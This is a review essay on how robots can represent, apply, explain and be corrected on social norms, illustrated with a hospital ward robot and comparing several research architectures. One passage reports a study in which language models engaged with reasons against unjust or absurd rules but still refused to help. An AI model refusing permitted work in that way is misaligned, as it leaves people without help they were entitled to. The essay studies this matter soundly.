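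SONAR can also adjust what its fuzzy words mean. When a rule mentions a "medium" distance, for example, the program observes people in situations where the rule applies, shifts its definition of "medium" towards the average distance, and widens or narrows the definition to match the spread of the data. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad left this feature out of the experiment with people and tested it on two simulated societies. A medium distance averaged 0.92 metres in one and 1 metre in the other, and in some runs the robot misread a fifth of the situations. They report that it learned adequate behaviour from relatively little data. Because both societies had the same rules, however, the robot only learned how far away people stand and did not have to learn whether standing at that distance is a norm.

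### Institutions

*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) separates what a norm requires from what it means in a particular place. Hospital wards, for example, often share a norm but carry it out differently. Announcing a visit may mean knocking where a ward has doors and saying hello where it has curtains.

The abstract level is the institution, which consists of roles, actions, artefacts (the relevant objects) and norms that connect them. The standard example is football. The norms require a goalkeeper to defend the goal, players to play inside the field, and each team to have one goalkeeper. A *grounding* supplies the particular people and places, which the institution leaves unspecified. When children play in a meadow, two trees become the goalposts and Tom becomes the goalkeeper. With a different grounding, the same institution can govern a match between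 robots.

An institution for medication rounds could look like this:

| Abstract term | Ward with doors | Ward with curtains |
|---|---|---|
| carrier (role) | the robot | the robot |
| patient (role) | the person in room 12 | the person in bay 4 |
| entrance (artefact) | the door | the curtain |
| announce (action) | play a knocking sound | say hello |
| enter (action) | drive to the bedside | drive past the curtain |

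The norm "the carrier announces the visit before the carrier enters" is the same in both columns. Unlike a norm store above a behaviour tree, the grounding also specifies that "drive to the bedside" counts as "enter".

However, actions are grounded through a fixed list of pairs. Driving to the bedside counts as entering only if the robot starts outside the room, and the list cannot represent that condition unless the designer splits the behaviour in two. Each agent also has only one role at a time. A nurse who becomes a patient on her own ward must be grounded as either a nurse or a patient, although colleagues might still consult her as a nurse, for example about the drug cupboard.

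The software uses the norms both to plan and to check behaviour. Tomic and colleagues present a trading example and then use the framework with real robots. Their norms can be obligations, prohibitions, requirements about where or in what order actions occur, or limits on how many agents may hold a role. A group can bring its norms to a new place, but the norms have no field for strength or prevalence, so they do not indicate which one to break first.

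### Rules as layers of a program

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes CO-SLEEC, which builds SLEEC rules directly into a robot's program. In context-oriented programming, one procedure can have several versions, called layers, and the current context determines which version runs.

For the curtain rule, the procedure has one version for each of the three outcomes. The version for a distressed user gives a warning as well as opening the curtains. A context listener watches for changes, and a manager activates the right layer. When the user asks for the curtains, the robot runs the active layer's version. Casadei and colleagues implemented this for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots.

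Their description gives two different rules for choosing the active exception. In the text, it is the last exception whose condition holds, but the formula also requires all earlier conditions to hold. If the user is dressed but distressed, the rule in the text selects the version with the warning, while the formula selects the default, which opens the curtains without a warning. The formula is probably the better one to implement, because it agrees with the logical translation of such rules by Troquard and colleagues.

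CO-SLEEC selects the layer when a request is made, and its description does not cover a change of context while a version is running. If the user starts to undress while the curtains are opening, a reactive behaviour tree with a guard would halt the motor at the next tick. In CO-SLEEC, the programmer would have to add such a check to the version itself.

Every clause in CO-SLEEC is an obligation, so a prohibition must be written as an instruction to do something else, such as refuse. The designer must therefore specify the alternative, which a bare guard in a behaviour tree leaves open. But each new exception needs a new piece of code, so staff can write rules that they cannot put into effect. Casadei and colleagues report no experiment.

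### Language models as a source of norms

A language model can contribute to any of these architectures without storing the norms. In SONAR, a model trained on Reddit discussions writes the robot's replies, and the designers' rules determine when the robot greets, how loudly it speaks and whether it says "Sir". The chatbot version used the same model, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model supplied any norms.

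The small model that Zhao and colleagues trained for *NormAct* supplies norms, but each norm exists only as a sentence in the planner's instructions for one scene. No lasting record of the norm remains for staff to correct, and the model may write a different sentence for the next scene.

A ward could instead use the model to draft norm records, which a nurse approves before the robot uses them. The model would be good at generating candidate norms, such as keeping quiet near a sleeping patient. Its figures for demand and prevalence would be less reliable, because they would reflect what people write about hospitals in general rather than what the staff of that ward do.

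A model could also check a finished plan and flag steps that break a norm. Like a run-time monitor, it needs an independent source of information, such as a stored list of the ward's norms.

### How the architectures compare

The table below compares the architectures on the six properties of human norms. "Demonstrated" means researchers ran a program or a robot in which the property worked, even if only in a simple simulation. "Proposed" means the design includes the property but researchers have not reported such a test. "Absent" means the design does not include it.

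| Architecture | Norm types | Context | Prevalence | Graded demand | Conflicts settled by demand | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree without norm records | proposed | proposed | absent | absent | absent | proposed |
| Decision process for each context (Malle and colleagues) | proposed | proposed | proposed | proposed | proposed | proposed |
| Temporal-logic planner (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | demonstrated | demonstrated | absent | demonstrated | demonstrated | absent |
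| Reinforcement learning with restraining bolts (Neufeld and colleagues) | demonstrated | demonstrated | absent | demonstrated, as a ranking | demonstrated, as a ranking | absent |
| Run-time norm adoption (van Riemsdijk and colleagues) | proposed | proposed | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| SONAR (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad) | demonstrated | demonstrated | absent | absent | absent | absent |
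| Institutions (Tomic and colleagues) | demonstrated | demonstrated | absent | absent | absent | demonstrated |
| CO-SLEEC (Casadei and colleagues) | absent | proposed | absent | absent | absent | proposed |

Alcaraz's advisers are not in the table because they determine whether a norm applies and could be attached to several of these architectures. "Structure" here means any explicit grouping of norms, such as a branch for one context or a default with its exceptions. None of these designs reproduces the networks that Malle and colleagues suspect exist in human memory.

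Prevalence is the column with the fewest entries, perhaps because a robot can choose its next action using only demand, which records what people want. Prevalence matters when the robot has to judge whether its records are still correct, but most of these designs assume that someone else keeps the norms up to date.

The two architectures that settle conflicts between norms by comparing their strengths were tested only in small simulated worlds. The systems that ran on real robots either avoided conflicts or had no strengths to compare. A designer who wants a real robot to settle conflicts by strength therefore has to combine architectures.

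### Combining them with a behaviour tree

The most obvious combination puts a planner above a behaviour tree. The planner schedules the robot's tasks over the next half hour, and the tree selects its action for the next tenth of a second. If the doctor's round is due to reach room 12 at ten o'clock, the planner can schedule the delivery there for half past nine. If the doctor comes early, the guard in the tree still stops the robot at the door. The tree then passes the reason back to the planner, which can send the robot to another patient instead of leaving it in the corridor.

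The planner and the behaviour tree have to read the same norm records. If the planner had no record of examinations, it would keep sending the robot to a door where the guard stops it. But the planner needs only the norms that affect later actions, which keeps its computation manageable. The tree can handle a norm such as "lower your voice" on its own.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues designed their mechanism to sit on top of any program that selects actions, so it could serve as a norm store above the tree. It would also be able to insert a step, such as disinfecting the wheels, which a store that can only veto actions cannot do. However, a blocked action should return "running" while the robot waits, because a failure could again send the robot in through the bathroom.

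A grounding table in the style of Tomic and colleagues would fit between the store and the tree. The store would hold the norm about entering, and the table would list the actions that count as entering on each ward, so adding a ward would require a new table but not a new tree. Fuzzy rules like those in SONAR could set the speaking volume and the distance from people, and write both values to the blackboard, where the action nodes read them.

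Reinforcement learning is best kept to single actions within the tree, such as steering past people in a crowded corridor. The robot can practise these actions in simulation, with penalties for coming too close, and ordinary guards around them still apply on the ward. If a learned action can't change what the guards check, such as the contents of the tray, it also can't avoid the norms they enforce by triggering exceptions.

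## Explaining, refusing and answering for violations

All the architectures so far use norms to choose actions. People also use norms in dealing with each other, when they give reasons, turn down requests, apologise, correct a colleague or complain. A robot can join in each of these practices to some degree, but it has to store more than the rule for the action:

| Practice | Example on the ward | What the robot must store besides the action rule |
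|---|---|---|
| Stating the norm behind an action | "I'm waiting because the doctor is examining the patient." | which norm records affected the action, and the facts and alternatives at that moment |
| Refusing a command | it won't fetch another patient's file for a visitor | who gave the command and with what authority, every reason against it, and something else to offer |
| Acknowledging a violation | it apologises for not knocking | what it did, which norm was in force, whom it affected and what caused it |
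| Accepting correction | a nurse tells it to speak more softly | who may change which norms, and the earlier version of the record |
| Objecting to someone else's violation | a visitor walks in on an examination | the norms for other people's roles, and whether the robot may speak up |

### Stating the norm

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that answers questions about its own behaviour. The agent follows rules written in temporal logic as far as it can. A user can ask what the rules are, what the agent did and how far it broke the rules. If the user asks why, the agent compares what it did with an alternative and checks both against the rules.

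Suppose the patient in room 12 asks in the morning why the robot ignored her question at three o'clock. A robot that minimises total norm violation could reply that answering would have been a slightly greater violation than staying silent (0.7 against 0.6). To report this truthfully, the robot needs a record of the norm strengths it used that night, because staff may have changed them since. A plain behaviour tree cannot make this comparison, because a failure status does not include a reason and the tree never scores the option it did not take.

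Agents trained without explicit norms have a similar difficulty. Scheutz and Little argue that such agents cannot genuinely explain why they acted as they did, because they represent only choices of action and not conflicts between norms. A designer could have a language model write the explanation, and patients might well find it convincing, but the model could name a norm that the robot never consulted. The explanation should therefore come from a log of the records that the robot read.

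The kind of reason the robot gives also matters. "My camera detected a drawn curtain" explains why the robot stopped, while "I stopped to protect the patient's privacy" justifies it. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when people disagreed with what the robot had done. The finding is useful for designers but a little worrying, because a well-phrased justification might also preserve trust in a robot that keeps making bad decisions.

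A robot cannot simply give the reasons a person would give. Vonasch studied an agent that offered people a cookie together with two dollars and explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from a robot, and it made them suspect more hidden costs, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. A hospital robot that fails to knock should therefore not explain the lapse by saying it was tired.

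### Refusing a command

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) outlines the life cycle of a command that a machine may refuse. The machine acknowledges the command, then either accepts it or refuses and gives grounds, which the person may be able to refute. The person can then override the refusal, which makes the machine deliberate again, except that they should not have this option when obeying would directly cause serious harm. On the ward, if the robot refused because an examination was in progress, a nurse could reply that the doctor had asked for the tablets, and the robot would reconsider. It should not hand over tablets when the wristband does not match, whatever the nurse says.

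Some commands are both wrong and beyond the robot's ability. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked which reason people want to hear when a robot refuses such a command. They recruited 101 Americans online and analysed the answers of 97. The participants watched videos in which a person asks Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push a cup onto a sleeping woman, drop it on her or throw it at her, in order of increasing difficulty. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made the request progressively more wrong.

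Each participant saw three of the nine combinations. After each one, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred:

| Reason in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Norm only | 132 | 45% |
| Norm and ability | 126 | 43% |
| Ability only | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

Almost nine in ten choices included the norm. The statistical analysis gave extreme evidence that neither the seriousness nor the difficulty of the request affected the choices. Participants disagreed about whether to mention the robot's ability. One said that the robot's ability to throw things should not decide whether it throws liquid on people. Another thought it worth knowing that the robot throws badly, because a user might ask it to throw something away.

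The experiment probably underestimates the value of mentioning ability, because Hanson and colleagues had told the participants beforehand what was difficult for the robot. Participants also rated even the mildest request as fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the results may not apply to commands that are only slightly rude.

A sequence in a behaviour tree stops at the first condition that fails, so the robot would find only one of the two reasons. Suppose a visitor asks the robot for another patient's file from a high shelf. If "shelf within reach?" comes before "allowed to take the file?", the robot will reply that the shelf is too high. Participants chose this kind of refusal least, and the visitor may return with a stepladder to get the file. The designer should have the robot check the norms first, or check every guard before it replies.

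*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse commands, adds the option of offering an alternative. When a supervisor asks for a crate above the robot's rated load, the robot can lift it anyway, express concern that somebody could get hurt, or offer to bring a dolly. To make such an offer on the ward, the robot needs to know what the person is trying to achieve, and neither the norm nor the ability check contains that information.

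### How people react to a robot that breaks norms

Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust*, tested what happens when a robot breaks norms and does not apologise. Lawrence's master's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023), gives the details. Participants played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each side had five turns to find objects in a laboratory, and participants believed each object they found was worth two dollars. Hidden experimenters partly controlled the robot.

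In one group of 30 people, the robot broke a norm on each of its last four turns:

- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object.
- It kept searching during half of the participant's turn.
- It made a loud noise, although everyone had been asked to keep quiet for researchers working nearby.
- It stole a cup from the participant's tray with a joking remark.

In the control group, also of 30, the robot gave up when it could not reach an object or ran out of time. Afterwards, the participants filled in questionnaires:

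| Measure (range) | Control group | Norm-breaking robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |
| User experience (8–40) | 30.45 | 28.97 | 0.195 |

The rise in discomfort is the most convincing result, because it is the only difference that would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six measures. The effects on trust and enjoyment might instead come from losing the game. People in the control group typically won, whereas the robot that broke norms often beat its opponent by one object. A control robot that won fairly would separate the effect of losing from the effect of the norm violations.

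The experiment does not show whether an apology would have helped. According to research that Hanson and colleagues review, explaining a failure repairs trust better than denying it or merely apologising. The right explanation depends on the cause. If the hospital robot failed to knock because of a map error, it should admit the mistake, but if it rushed in because the patient was calling for help, it should give that reason. The robot can tell these cases apart later only if it recorded the cause at the time.

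Answering for a violation usually involves more than words. A nurse who apologises can also make amends or face consequences, but the robot loses nothing by apologising. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* treats accountability as part of the wider system of people and machines an agent operates in. This suggests that the ward robot should apologise to the patient and also send a report to whoever can correct the map.

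### Correcting and being corrected

In the Norm Learning Game, people correct a robot's proposals before it acts. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes a system that lets a user question an agent about its norms and change them in ordinary language. The user can start a sentence with "suppose" to find out what effect a change would have. For example, a nurse could ask what the robot would have done last night without the norm to be quiet, and decide whether to relax that norm.

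The system accepts only norms with a single temporal operator, "always" or "eventually". The nurse could say that the robot must never be in the room without having knocked, but not that it must eventually answer whenever a patient asks a question, because that norm needs both operators.

A robot that accepts correction must also reject some corrections. A visitor might tell the robot that the patient would not mind if it revealed her diagnosis. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) cite the sociologists Sykes and Matza's classic account of how people excuse their violations, for instance by claiming that nobody gets hurt or that a higher norm applies. Some of these claims are true, so the robot needs to know who may change a norm and which reasons count as exceptions.

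A robot can do harm by objecting too harshly to someone's behaviour, as well as by staying silent. Hanson and colleagues cite evidence that a robot's responses can weaken people's norms, and that a disproportionate rebuke makes the robot less likeable. The robot could match its response to the norm's demand strength, calling a loud phone call "frowned upon" but interrupting a visitor who reaches for the drip. The robot also has to be sure of what it has seen. If it mistakes a relative for a stranger, a public rebuke would be much worse than a quiet message to a nurse.

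### The wording and the spirit of a norm

A robot can do exactly what a norm requires and still miss what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of the norm, meaning the often unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change. In one of their examples, a moderator tells a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed together. He is obeying her earlier instruction but not cooperating. In another, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited at a crossing and blocked the only ramp that a wheelchair user could take off the road.

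On the ward, the robot could wait outside during an examination with its camera pointing through a gap in the curtain. This would satisfy the recorded norm "do not enter" but would not protect the patient's privacy. A designer could add "do not film", but Arnold and Scheutz doubt that extra clauses or more training data will capture everything people understand by a norm. An agent that learns only from behaviour may never have seen anyone push a pedestrian out of the path of a truck, and would then have no reason to do it. For a request such as "show her some respect", it is unclear how many rated examples would be enough.

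They propose that a robot learn in four steps, which can overlap:

1. It learns which situations belong to a norm's context, even if they have no physical feature in common. People ask for directions in car parks, in hotels and by phone.
2. It learns explicit representations of the norms for that context.
3. It learns which consistent set of these norms to follow when they conflict.
4. It learns which actions best achieve its goals within that set.

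Arnold and Scheutz consider only the last step solved. They argue from examples and have not built a system that grasps the spirit of a norm.

One modest step for the hospital robot would be to add a purpose to each norm record, such as "privacy" for the norm about examinations. The robot could then infer from the purpose that it should turn its camera away. But it might also infer that a drawn curtain already protects the patient's privacy, so it can enter. It seems safer to let the robot use a purpose to add precautions on its own, but require a person's approval before it uses one to set aside a prohibition, except in listed emergencies.

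Knowing the reasons behind a rule may not be enough either. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 language model configurations for help in breaking rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases but still declined to help. The requests were written and another language model classified the replies, so the figure is weak evidence about robots on a ward. The result still suggests that designers should test separately whether a system recognises an exception and whether it acts on one.

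### Norms that people settle as they go

In their earlier paper on extended norms, Arnold and Scheutz question whether a robot could hold its norms entirely in memory, even with purposes added. They build on the extended mind, the idea that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can form part of a person's thinking. They argue that a norm similarly depends partly on external cues and on how people and machines apply it together.

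Suppose the robot stops at the door of room 12 and asks, "Shall I come in?" The doctor says, "Yes, but leave the tablets by the sink." The two have just agreed on a new norm, which may apply only to this visit. The robot has to store who agreed to it and when it expires.

The robot still seems to need internal norms about when to ask, whose answer counts and what to do if nobody replies, as may happen at three in the morning. Arnold and Scheutz's claim is therefore more persuasive as a reason to leave some records incomplete until people fill them in than as a reason to store fewer records.

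### Seven troubles with robots that follow norms

A robot could get all of this right and still uphold norms that it should not. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert list seven troubles with norm-compliant robots. The examples below adapt theirs to a hospital:

| Trouble | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | the robot follows one group's norms and offends another | it asks all visitors to uncover their faces, including women who cover them for religious reasons |
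| Paternalism | a few people decide what is good for everyone else | it ignores patients who swear |
| Tyranny of the majority | a vote overrides the minority | 51% want silence after eight, so nobody may play music |
| Pluralistic ignorance | people uphold a norm that most of them privately dislike | nobody questions the consultant |
| Paths of least resistance | people keep following a norm they want to abandon, because changing takes effort | staff give the robot a male voice for issuing instructions |
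| Outdated norms | people drop a norm and the robot does not | it still offers to shake hands after an epidemic |
| Robot-induced norm change | the robot's presence creates new norms that people may not want | staff come to accept that a robot can keep a lonely patient company instead of a person |

Pluralistic ignorance is perhaps the most serious problem for a robot that relies on norm records, because it distorts the evidence for both demand and prevalence. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who joined in binge drinking because they wrongly believed that their classmates approved of it.

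Suppose most nurses on a ward privately think that anyone should query a doctor's dosage, but each believes that the others would disapprove. In a survey, they say that one does not question the consultant, and the robot never sees anyone do it. For the action "question the consultant", it stores a demand of −0.7 and a prevalence of 0.95, where prevalence is the share of people who refrain. When an order contains ten times the usual dose, the robot says nothing, and a new nurse who notices its silence has one more reason to think that speaking up is wrong.

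This record is correct by the definition of a norm, because people follow the instruction and demand it of each other. More data of the same kind would only make the robot more confident.

### Would community review be enough?

The community could review the robot's norms, but how well this works depends on how the hospital asks. An open meeting with the consultant in the room would probably produce the same silence as before. An anonymous survey could ask each nurse what she thinks people should do and what she expects her colleagues to say. If the answers to the two questions differ widely, the ward has found a norm that it may want to drop. The robot should store the two sets of answers separately.

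Even a perfect survey leaves the minority outvoted. Coggins and Steinert recommend design methods that include marginalised groups. These would at least reveal the groups' objections, but someone must still decide whether an objection from three patients outweighs the preference of thirty.

Regular updates help with outdated norms, but only after a delay. When the first nurse stops shaking hands, the robot cannot tell whether she is breaking a norm or starting a new one. Norms that the robot brings about are even harder to handle, because nobody can ask about them before it arrives. The hospital would have to repeat the review after some months and compare the ward with one that has no robot.

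In an earlier paper, Olson argues that a system that learns norms only from people depends on luck in what they teach it. He wants designers to add moral guard rails, which are basic norms that do not depend on this teaching. A rule that the robot always reports a dangerous dose would have solved the case above. But whoever chooses the guard rails decides for everybody else, so the objection of paternalism applies here too. It is weak for a short list of rules against serious harm and grows stronger as the list extends to manners.

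Arnold and Scheutz reply to Coggins and Steinert that people also rely on norms to bring about change, and that interactive robots can hardly ignore norms altogether. They also tell critics more generally that a system without explicit norms is just as open to error and abuse. This is a good argument for writing norms down where people can criticise them. But people may still overlook the norms that need criticism, so the ward also needs a person who handles complaints and has the authority to change the records.

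### Does the robot act because people demand it?

The earlier test of whether a robot complies with a norm or merely conforms to it was to change the stored demand and watch the robot's behaviour. This checks only whether the stored demand affects what the robot does. If the staff stop caring about knocking and nobody updates the robot, it still passes the test, but it now knocks because of a number that people's past demands produced.

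A robot knocks because people demand it only if its record of their demands changes when the demands change, and its behaviour changes when the record changes. A robot with a fixed knocking sound meets neither condition, and one with an outdated record meets only the second. An engineer can test both by changing what the staff ask for and checking whether the record changes, and then whether the behaviour does.

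Some philosophers would say that this is still not enough, even with better record-keeping, because the robot responds to the fact that people demand something but never treats their demand as a reason. A person who complies can regard the demand as fair, resent it or feel bound by it, whereas the robot only uses a quantity in a calculation.

A fixed guard is easier to verify than a chain of surveys, records and thresholds, which is a practical reason to ignore the distinction. It may well be the better design for a robot that works on one ward for a year under norms that hardly change.

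Only a robot with both links can adapt as the ward's customs change, or truthfully say, "I knock because people here expect it." It should probably not say, "I knock because I respect you." Arnold and Scheutz warn that a robot that appears to understand norms can lead people to credit it with a sensitivity it does not have.

The choice can differ from norm to norm. It makes sense for knocking to depend on what people demand, but this would be dangerous for the wristband check, because the robot would start handing out the wrong tablets if a careless ward stopped insisting on the check. The designer should fix that guard in place. If a nurse then asks the robot why it refuses, the truthful answer is that the hospital does not allow anyone on the ward to switch the check off.
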